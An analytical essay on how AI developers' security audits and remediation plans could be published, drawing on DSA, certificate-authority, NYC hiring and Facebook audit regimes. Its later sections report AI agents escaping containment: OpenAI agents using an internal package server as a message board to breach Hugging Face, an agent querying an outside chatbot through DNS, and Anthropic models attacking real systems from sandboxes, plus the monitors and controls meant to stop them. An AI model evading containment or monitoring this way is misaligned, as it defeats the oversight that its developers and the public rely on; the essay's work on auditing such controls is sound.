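| Access and time | One researcher from each group, under escort, for three weeks; code, documents and some technical staff | 1 |
| Method and sampling | Not reported | 0 |
| Findings with severity | Several flaws, two of them described; no severity ratings reported | ½ |
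| Opinion and confidence | No overall judgement reported | 0 |
| What the assessors couldn't check | They had not verified OpenAI's repairs | 1 |
| Marked redactions | OpenAI could redact; the assessors couldn't independently disclose the cuts | ½ |
| Conflicts of interest | Not reported | 0 |
| Registration | Not reported | 0 |

A total of four out of ten is low, but the review was still informative because it reported flaws that nobody could have honestly reported in a sound system. Besides the flaw that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring, the researchers found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

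The missing items matter more for interpreting what the researchers didn't find. Readers can't tell how much of the monitoring system two people managed to examine in three weeks, or whether they considered the system adequate apart from the flaws they found. If the same summary had listed no flaws, it would have been only mildly reassuring. The researchers' access to code and staff resembled that of an AAL-2 audit, but the time they had was closer to AAL-1.

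The assessors could have raised the score, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, by stating their criteria, rating the flaws, giving an overall opinion with a confidence level, and disclosing their financial ties to OpenAI. Listing every passage that OpenAI had removed would have required a different agreement.

### When the list becomes a ceremony

Developers and assessors could learn to complete such a list without making anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people judged by a measure will work to improve it and neglect its purpose. A developer might register an audit in advance, mark every redaction and disclose every payment, but choose a scope so narrow that the developer was certain to pass. Standards may also take years to revise, while AI capabilities change within months.

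Some existing audit steps look like formalities. The first step in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines is to confirm that policies for model assurance exist and that the developer tracks their versions. Suppose a developer has a 30 per cent chance of a serious weakness, and that 95 per cent of weak developers and 99 per cent of sound ones have such policies. Confirming that the policies exist lowers the chance of a serious weakness only to 29 per cent. The same guidelines also recommend checking a developer's inventory of models against its training logs, which is much more useful because a careless developer is likely to fail.

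One reply is to judge each item by the same test as the whole report, and to drop it if badly secured developers can satisfy it as easily as well-secured ones. For example, a disclosed sample size passes only if the auditor drew the sample, because a badly secured company could pick 100 records that show no problems.

Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of audits fixed but let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. An auditor can do this and still fix the criteria beforehand by reporting each departure from the registered plan and the reason for it. Dropping the list of criteria would be worse, since a developer could then look for an auditor with convenient standards.

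They also propose an independent body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Inspectors could give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusion, a test that is hard to pass with paperwork alone. Because they expect that such a body may take time to set up, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay in the meantime for public studies of audit quality, including how often auditors agree when they have the same evidence. Without such studies, readers can tell that a favourable report has all ten features, but not how often reports like it are right. Older industries have a record of how their audits turned out, which includes audits that passed failing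 organisations.

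## What happened where published audits became routine

Outside audits are mandatory for large online platforms, companies that issue the web's security certificates, employers that use hiring software, and companies under privacy orders from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In each case the audited company pays the auditor, and at least part of the result becomes public. These audits show how auditors, companies and regulators behave once reports appear regularly, though none covers the theft of model weights.

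### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law regulating online platforms. Article 37 requires every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, such as assessing "systemic risks" like harm to children.

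*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the law's list of what each report must contain. The auditor has to name itself, state the period covered, summarise its main findings, list the third parties it consulted and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them.

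*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the platform must then take the measures needed to carry out the recommendations. Within a month it writes an audit implementation report describing those measures. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and sets out any alternative. The platform publishes both the audit report and the implementation report, but may first remove confidential information and details that would weaken its security. It sends the European Commission the full versions, with its reasons for each removal.

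The first reports were due by 28 November 2024. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, counted negative reports for 18 of the 19 platforms. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* identifies Wikipedia as the exception. It also reports that in the second round, only Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports. The percentages in the table come from KPMG (2026) and seem to count conclusions about individual duties, not whole platforms.

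| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines covered | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 18 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| Report not yet published | 0 | 2 |
| Individual conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |

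The overall opinions look far worse than the individual conclusions because one failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. Suppose 60 of them apply to a platform, and it has an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each one. Its chance of passing all 60 is 0.94⁶⁰, or about 2 per cent. The overall opinion also doesn't distinguish a platform that breaks one minor rule from one that breaks twenty important ones, so readers have to compare the conclusions duty by duty.

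That comparison is difficult because auditors interpret the duties differently. For example, platforms must give influencers a tool for declaring that a post is advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the reports on eight platforms and found that all had passed, even though the auditors apparently interpreted this duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. The fall in negative conclusions between the two rounds may mean that platforms improved, or that auditors read the law more leniently.

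Academics who read the first round of audits were mostly disappointed. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists gaps in the audits that it considers illegitimate, and describes auditors as reluctant to interpret the law or meaningfully assess systemic risks, especially those from recommendation systems. It did find the reports useful for revealing the benchmarks that platforms had set for their own compliance. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the audits of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and criticised their compliance-style methods. One duty it considered is offering users recommendations that aren't based on profiling, and an auditor can confirm that this setting exists without testing whether it changes what users see.

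In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied how auditors had checked the transparency practices of all 19 services. Researchers had long doubted that the figures platforms report about themselves were accurate and complete, and had called for them to be verified. Zornetta found significant difficulties in the verification too, so some doubt may still be warranted about audited figures.

### An auditor that criticised its client

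Auditors can also decline to give an opinion, which they call a disclaimer. KPMG (2025) found that every first-round report had remarks of some kind, some of them disclaimers. Open investigations by the Commission are one cause, and KPMG's later review found that the investigations still constrained the overall conclusions in the second round. Auditors have an understandable reason to hold back, since the Commission may soon contradict them, but these disclaimers fall on the subjects where the Commission already suspects a problem.

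FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, gave it negative opinions even on matters that the Commission was investigating, including its management of systemic risks. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), this broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did most of the early audits, were trying to establish through an industry coalition. X appears to have replaced FTI for the next round, while other platforms kept their auditors. X may have had another reason for the change, but other auditors could see that FTI had lost the client after criticizing it.

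FTI's later work for Pornhub is better evidence for publishing audits. Pornhub refuses to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that the checks would drive people to less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. FTI rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Anyone can read the dispute and see that the company hasn't changed its position. However, the two examples may partly reflect FTI's own standards, and a harsh report has so far not changed what Pornhub does.

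Scott and Jahangir add that these documents measure companies against the risks named in the law and don't establish whether users are safe. The reports are also long and legalistic, so Tech Policy Press, Scott and Jahangir's publisher, built a searchable library of risk assessments, audits and implementation reports. Readers can use it to check whether one year's recommendations reappear the next. The Commission began evaluating the whole law on 4 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) gives November 2027 as the target for finishing.

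### Certificate issuers and DigiNotar

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate that confirms the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for almost any website, so an intruder who breaks into one small authority can impersonate sites that have never used it.

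Browser makers require organizations that issue website security certificates to pass a yearly audit and publish the auditor's statement. Most auditors use either WebTrust, a set of criteria from the accounting profession, or standards from ETSI, a European standards body. Issuers hire and pay their own auditors.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer that also supplied the Dutch government, had passed its audits. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but did not tell the public or the browser makers. The break-in became public in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome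 and asked about it in a public forum. The main browser makers soon removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found elementary failures. The software on DigiNotar's public web servers was out of date, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. All the servers that issued certificates belonged to one Windows domain, so one weak administrator password gave access to all of them. A competent penetration tester would probably have found these faults within days. But the audit criteria of the time dealt mainly with policies and procedures, which can be sound on paper even if the issuer loses control of the machine that signs its certificates. An auditor could apply the criteria without trying to break in.

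The industry did much more than tighten audits. Network security rules that took effect in 2013 require issuers to scan for vulnerabilities and commission penetration tests. A system called Certificate Transparency also records certificates in public logs that anyone can search. Since 2018, Chrome and Apple's Safari have rejected new certificates unless the issuer has logged them. A company that monitors the logs can spot a certificate for its own website that it never ordered. An intruder could still break into an issuer, but would normally have to log a false certificate publicly for those browsers to accept it.

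Issuers must also explain their mistakes in public incident reports, where browser makers, rivals and independent researchers question them. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used such evidence to publish a list of problems with the Chinese issuer WoSign, including certificates that WoSign had backdated to get around a ban on an outdated algorithm. Mozilla stopped trusting WoSign's new certificates and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited the company. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a much larger issuer, citing public incident reports that showed a pattern of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve.

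Yearly audits still matter because they cover what outsiders can't observe, such as who may enter the room with the signing equipment. But browser makers no longer depend on the auditor to learn that an issuer is failing.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their website and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the world's first to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

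The central number in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects members of different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer with a very low ratio complies with this law as long as it posts the audit, though it may be breaking other laws.

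In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything missing. Eighteen employers, about 5 per cent, had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

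According to Wright and colleagues, nobody can conclude that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Some employers may not use such a tool at all. Others may use one but decide that the law doesn't apply, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. Two employers could rent identical software but have different legal duties because they give its scores different weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider can't check that claim, since it depends on how the company makes decisions internally. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that violate the law.

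This is Dye's model of disclosure in practice, since the employers that publish nothing include some with no results to publish and others that are hiding theirs. The published results look suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios across 13 different audit reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Hiring tools may really be that fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so some employers would save money by breaking the publication rule.

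Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours on a wider search. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but these included only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The city keeps no central collection. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. Unless a publication rule requires companies to keep old reports online, it is hard to see whether anything has improved.

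Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues found that this could hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 150 of another 400 applicants who didn't state their sex. If those 400 were half men and half women, and all 150 selected were men, the true ratio would be about 0.69. That is the worst case for an even split, and the true ratio is probably higher, but a reader who sees only the 0.9 wouldn't know that 0.69 is possible.

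Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined the postings of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

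The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. Those who did complain might not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, operators misdirected 75 per cent of them. The department had also arranged to get technical help from the city's technology office but made little use of it.

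The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more resources to carry them out. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 new posts and a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The Comptroller's figures cover the period up to June 2025, so they don't measure the expanded department's performance.

### The assessment that passed Facebook

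The FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving users about who could see their information. The settlement, which took effect as an order in 2012, required an outside assessment of the company's privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. Facebook had learned in late 2015, during the period PwC examined, that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained personal data on its users, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook’s practices were A-OK* (2018). The estimated number of users affected eventually reached 87 million.

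It isn't publicly known whether Facebook told PwC about this major incident. If it didn't, PwC's methods failed to uncover something its client knew about. If it did, PwC thought the controls were effective anyway, which would be more troubling because better access to information wouldn't have changed the result.

The wording of the opinion helps explain how PwC could have reached it. PwC (2018) found the controls effective "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", a document in which Facebook's managers described their own programme. The firm also stated that it hadn't examined whether Facebook complied with privacy law. It used inquiry, observation and inspection, according to a copy released in June 2018. As in a SOC 2 audit, an accountant can carry out all three competently and still miss a danger that the managers left out of their description, such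 as what an outside app developer does with data after collecting it.

Hardly anyone outside could have noticed at the time. EPIC, an American privacy group, had to file a freedom-of-information request for the reports in March 2018, when the scandal was already in the news (EPIC, 2018). The public copy of the 2017 assessment had 54 pages, more than half of them fully redacted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). The FTC, however, had the power to read the assessments in full and question them. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, criticised the reliance on assessors that companies choose, and told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to supervise privacy "on the cheap".

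PwC's next assessment had a very different tone. In June 2019 the firm told Facebook that it couldn't complete the work, but that if it had, it would have found the controls not effective enough to provide reasonable assurance. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* notes that the FTC was investigating Facebook at the time. PwC probably looked harder, or wrote more bluntly, once it knew that others would check its conclusions, although Facebook's controls may instead have got worse in two years.

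The FTC's new order for Facebook in July 2019 addressed part of the criticism. It requires the assessor to gather and test its own evidence rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can also remove the assessor, so the assessor now has to satisfy the FTC as well as Facebook.

### Which differences explain the outcomes

| | Who sets the criteria | Who pays | What is public | Who can act on a bad result |
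|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms (DSA) | EU law, with benchmarks that platforms often define themselves | The platform | Audit and implementation reports, with redactions | The European Commission, which can impose fines |
| Certificate issuers | Browser makers and industry bodies | The issuer | Audit statements, incident reports and logs of certificates | Each browser maker, by removing the issuer |
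| Hiring tools (Local Law 144) | City rules that fix the statistics but no passing score | The employer or its software supplier | A summary of the latest audit | The city, by fining the employer; applicants, by not applying |
| Facebook's assessments under the 2012 order | The FTC's order, in general terms; Facebook's managers, in detail | Facebook | Redacted copies, released by the FTC | The FTC |

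The audited company pays the auditor in all four cases, so payment can't explain why the certificate regime now works better than the others, though it may make all four worse than they could be. X's change of auditor is the clearest sign that a client can put pressure on the whole market without asking anyone to alter a report.

Longer published audits have not always had more effect. DSA reports are much longer than the auditors' statements on certificate issuers, yet browser makers have removed several issuers, while Pornhub has ignored the same DSA audit criticism for two years.

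The most important factor seems to be whether someone who can punish the company also has evidence that neither the company nor its auditor controls. Browser makers have such evidence in the certificate logs and public incident reports. The FTC could punish Facebook but relied on PwC for much of its information, and PwC relied on Facebook's managers. In New York, the department could impose fines but could see only what employers had chosen to post, and it missed most of the problems even in those postings. The DSA falls between these cases. The Commission can run its own investigations, but the disclaimers suggest that auditors decline to give an opinion when it does, so it may get less from the audits when it needs them most.

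Comparing such different industries can't settle the matter, because certificates are also easier to check than privacy or the safety of children. Changes within a single regime are better evidence. Certificate issuers already published audits in 2011, and they paid for them then, as they do now. Since then, the main additions have been technical testing, public logs, and browser makers who act on what they find in those logs. Facebook had the same assessor under the same order in 2017 and 2019, but in 2019 the FTC was investigating. In both cases, results became more informative after outsiders had other ways to learn the facts.

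The next most important factor is who controls the scope. New York's employers decide whether the law applies to them, and Facebook's managers wrote the description that PwC tested. A company with that power can keep the auditor from producing a bad result, so it rarely needs to hide one. An informative report states its scope and exclusions, and that statement is more useful if someone other than the company has approved it.

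### Where the comparison with AI developers is weak

Some of New York's difficulties wouldn't arise with audits of AI developers. There are only a handful of well-known frontier developers, so the public could easily notice which of them had published no audit. It would be harder to notice that an audit had left out a system, because outsiders wouldn't know about an unreleased model that a developer never mentions, any more than they would know about an employer's unannounced screening tool.

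The certificate regime is the most attractive model and the hardest to copy. Public logs can catch a false certificate because it has to be shown to a browser to be useful, whereas stolen model weights can be used without being shown to anyone. A developer's incident reports would be a partial substitute, but they depend on the developer noticing and reporting the incident. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with reviews after serious incidents or new releases, and with automated monitoring of the things that change fastest. Automated monitoring most resembles the public logs, although it would take place mostly inside the company.

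AI developers also have no equivalent of the browser maker, which can shut a certificate issuer out of most of its market while websites buy certificates from other issuers. A large customer can leave a developer, but other customers may stay. Governments could restrict a developer's sales, but this would do considerable harm to businesses that depend on its models. Even browser makers move slowly against an important issuer. Google decided in 2017 to stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, but didn't complete the change until late 2018, to give websites time to replace their certificates.

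Publishing an audit is riskier for an AI developer than for a platform or an employer, whose audits of advertising labels or hiring statistics contain little that would help an attacker. The certificate issuers' practice is therefore a better guide than the long DSA reports to what a developer could safely publish about its network. Certificate issuers publish a short audit statement every year and give most of the detail in accounts of particular failures.

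When a browser maker stops trusting a certificate issuer, it limits the damage because its browser rejects the false certificates from then on. No customer or regulator can do the same for stolen weights, because the thief keeps a working copy whatever happens to the developer. Public evidence of past failures can persuade a developer to improve its security, but not in time to protect weights that have already been stolen.

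## Remediation plans and checking that they were carried out

A remediation plan lists the repairs an AI developer will make in response to an assessor's findings or an incident. Outsiders depend on this plan because they can't see whether the developer has repaired a server, whereas browser makers can check some of a certificate issuer's promises in public logs. A useful plan gives each repair an owner, a deadline and a test that someone other than the developer carries out. OpenAI and Anthropic published lists of repairs within a week of each other in late August 2026.

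### One finding from report to closure

The worst finding in the hypothetical audit of weight storage was that six of 40 systems let an employee acting alone copy the model weights. The table shows what happens to that finding up to its full publication.

| Date | What happens | What the developer can publish | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | The assessor reports the finding and rates it serious | One serious finding is open | The weakness and the six systems |
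| 22 April | The head of infrastructure becomes its owner, with a deadline of 30 June | The deadline | The owner's name |
| 24 April | As an interim measure, the developer takes copying rights away from all but four employees | An interim measure is in place | How it works |
| 19 June | Engineers change the six systems so that they refuse to copy weights without a second person's approval | The developer reports a repair, which awaits a retest | The details of the repair |
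| 25 June | The assessor tries all 40 systems and gets past the new rule on one of them, through an emergency account | The retest failed and the finding is still open | The emergency account |
| 8 July | A second repair passes the retest | The finding is closed, eight days late | Technical details, for another 30 days |
| 7 August | The developer publishes an account of the weakness | The weakness, both repairs and the failed retest | The names of the systems |

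Until 7 August, the public doesn't even learn that the finding concerns copying by employees, because a dishonest employee could use that hint. The 30-day wait follows the timing of coordinated disclosure.

Assigning an owner to each weakness is useful because people can notice a weakness without anyone taking charge of it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the company's research network on 27 June 2026. Responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. A named owner might have understood the significance of the message board, which OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response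 hadn't grasped.

The same report shows why the assessor in the example tried all 40 systems and not just the original six. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It rebuilt the server, removed a password that many workloads shared, and blocked the vulnerable routes. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed the next day. On 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the public internet through it by exploiting a different flaw. The server would have passed a retest that only repeated the old attack. A better retest would have had skilled testers try to reach the internet by any route, as the agents did.

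### How a plan can fail

A developer that promises to "strengthen access controls" commits to almost nothing, because any improvement, however small, would fulfil the promise. An assessor could test a commitment such as "from 30 June, none of the 40 systems will copy weights without a second person's approval". If that commitment had no date, the developer could leave the weakness unfixed for years without breaking its word.

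Plans can also leave out weaknesses that a developer has decided not to fix. Suppose one of the six systems is due for retirement in September, and the developer chooses not to repair it. That may be sensible, but a plan that lists only the other five repairs will look complete. The plan should record the sixth system as an accepted risk, with the name of the executive who accepted it and a date for reviewing the decision. The Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms to explain publicly why they rejected an auditor's recommendation.

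The easiest failure to miss is a repair that the developer wrongly reports as complete. Engineers who misunderstood a weakness may repeat the mistake when they test their repair. Suppose 20 of 100 repairs don't work, and the developer's own checks catch half of these. The developer then declares 90 findings closed, but 10 of them, or about 11 per cent, are still unfixed. If an assessor retests the repairs and catches 18 of the 20 failures, only two of the 82 findings declared closed are still unfixed, or about 2 per cent. A public list should therefore distinguish repairs reported by the developer from those confirmed by the assessor.

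### OpenAI's plan of 26 August

OpenAI's technical report ends with a plan of action covering security, monitoring, model training, and incident response. The table lists the plan's main commitments. The last column contains suggested tests, which are not part of the plan.

| Commitment | State on 26 August, by OpenAI's account | How an assessor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit research clusters' outgoing connections to approved destinations | Under way | Try to reach other destinations |
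| Keep high-risk workloads off the internet, including by indirect routes | In force | Look for an indirect route |
| Run high-risk model code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls | In force | Disable one layer and attack the other |
| Use OpenAI's own models to keep testing its research systems | In development | Plant a weakness and see whether they find it |
| Monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools | Partly in place | Measure the share of such workloads covered |
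| Notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light | A goal | Time the notices |
| Pause the activity if the teams on call can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | Expected of staff | Time the pauses |
| Build tools that can halt evaluations across the company | In development | Stage an emergency stop |
| Set thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves in training | Not stated | Compare past cases with the thresholds |
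| Define which behaviour staff must escalate, and who can stop the work | In development | Run a drill |

An assessor with enough access could measure most of these commitments, but a reader of the report can't. Only the two 30-minute rules contain a number, and none of the commitments has a calendar date. The plan doesn't define which workloads count as high-risk. It also lists finished and unfinished work together under "Changes made", so readers have to judge progress from the verb tenses.

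OpenAI had fair reasons not to publish deadlines. It was rebuilding much of its research infrastructure and may not have known how long that would take, and an intruder could infer from a public deadline how long a weakness may last. OpenAI could have given the deadlines to an assessor in confidence and let the assessor publish how many OpenAI met.

OpenAI names two bodies that reviewed the repair work: its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of its own safety leaders, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders had narrower tasks. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings and suggest improvements. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The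 plan doesn't provide for an outsider to retest the repairs.

The plan's most specific claim is that OpenAI's current monitoring of the models' chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An assessor could check this by running the monitors over the July transcripts, though monitors that detect this attack may still miss future ones.

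Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found some good practical measures in OpenAI's plan but thought the company was wrong to treat the problem as mostly practical. If he is right, OpenAI could complete every network repair and still have models that look for ways around the next barrier.

### The incident of 20 September

Twenty-five days after OpenAI published the plan, one of its agents again got around the company's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account. During training, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the training environment's Domain Name System (DNS) resolver, the service that looks up internet addresses,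 could reach the public internet. It used DNS requests to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France got the right answer, it sent 18 more, four of them about how to search the web, fetch websites or open a wider connection.

The August plan had warned that shared services could give a workload this kind of indirect path to the internet, and stated that OpenAI was isolating, restricting or replacing those services. OpenAI evidently hadn't yet dealt properly with one of them, the DNS resolver. Penetration testers have long known that data can leave a closed network through DNS, so an outside retest might well have found the gap before the agent did.

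Monitoring worked better than containment. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later, well within the 30-minute goal for notifying staff. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

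Whether this broke the plan's other 30-minute rule, the one for pausing, depends on how serious the alert was. That rule applies when on-call teams are paged, which happens for the most severe alerts, such as a breach of "a critical security boundary". Press accounts don't give the alert's severity. If the rule applied, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. If it didn't, an agent could reach the public internet without triggering OpenAI's strictest response.

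OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its public products kept running. The company said its safety case, the argument that its precautions were adequate, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model could in fact reach the internet, and although monitoring detected this, detection alone didn't end the run.

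Before ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming, in which testers attack the system. It judges for itself whether it has met both conditions. It also limited which DNS requests the environment accepts and added blocking controls at two separate layers, either of which it says would have prevented the escape. It abandoned the affected training run, even though the training had already correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. Penalising a behaviour doesn't guarantee that a model will stop it, so the plan's commitments on training may not prevent the behaviour they target.

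OpenAI's August plan described some of the network repairs as under way, so an attentive reader could have known they were unfinished. But the plan didn't say which training environments still had gaps, how many there were, or when OpenAI expected to close them. The statement that high-risk workloads had no indirect internet access might even have suggested that the most important work was complete. Because the plan had no deadlines, nobody can say that OpenAI missed one. Outsiders learned of the gap only because OpenAI published an account of the incident five days later.

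Little independent evidence about the other repairs has appeared since. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring came out in October, but it covered the system as it stood on 21 July, before the plan. In November, METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of a broader study of monitoring.

### Anthropic's measures of 31 August

Anthropic's list addressed a different failure, in which its models reached real computers from test environments that an outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is clearer than OpenAI's plan about which measures were complete. By 31 August, Anthropic had moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and deployed a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into permitted and suspicious ones. When a model tries to escape its test environment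 or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. With these measures in place, Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations.

Anthropic was still fixing several sandbox misconfigurations that a search of recent evaluation transcripts had found. Models had used them, though this had not led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

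Anthropic had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and most of this training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were to stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand, and others until Anthropic deployed an updated classifier, which it planned to do "soon". These conditions are better than a bare promise of caution because they specify what has to happen before each environment reopens. But Anthropic didn't publish how many environments were paused, set a date for the reviews or name an outsider to check them, so it could reopen the last environment without anyone outside noticing.

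The most testable part of the post is a set of rules for organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
- Before an evaluation, the tester has the model look for flaws in the sandbox and try to escape from it, under close supervision. The model must stop and report if it succeeds.
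- The tester confirms that each task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way outside it.
- Every prompt states what the model may attack, and gives limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, whereas "You do not have internet access" is not, because it may be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes beyond the permitted scope.

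An assessor could check each of these rules from logs and prompts. Anthropic asked every such organisation to commit to them and resumed outside cyber evaluations on that basis. Its post doesn't mention inspections or penalties, so the public has to assume that the testers comply. The exception is evaluations that need internet access, for which Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

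Anthropic also described a security programme that began in April, before the incidents came to light. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. This is close to a proper status report, but Anthropic didn't publish the criteria or say which teams hadn't met them.

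### What happened after Anthropic's post

Nine days later, Anthropic delivered the promised analysis of its own incidents, which showed the danger of closing a finding too early. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. A developer that accepted this explanation could have fixed the internet connection and closed the finding. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, dismissing strong evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

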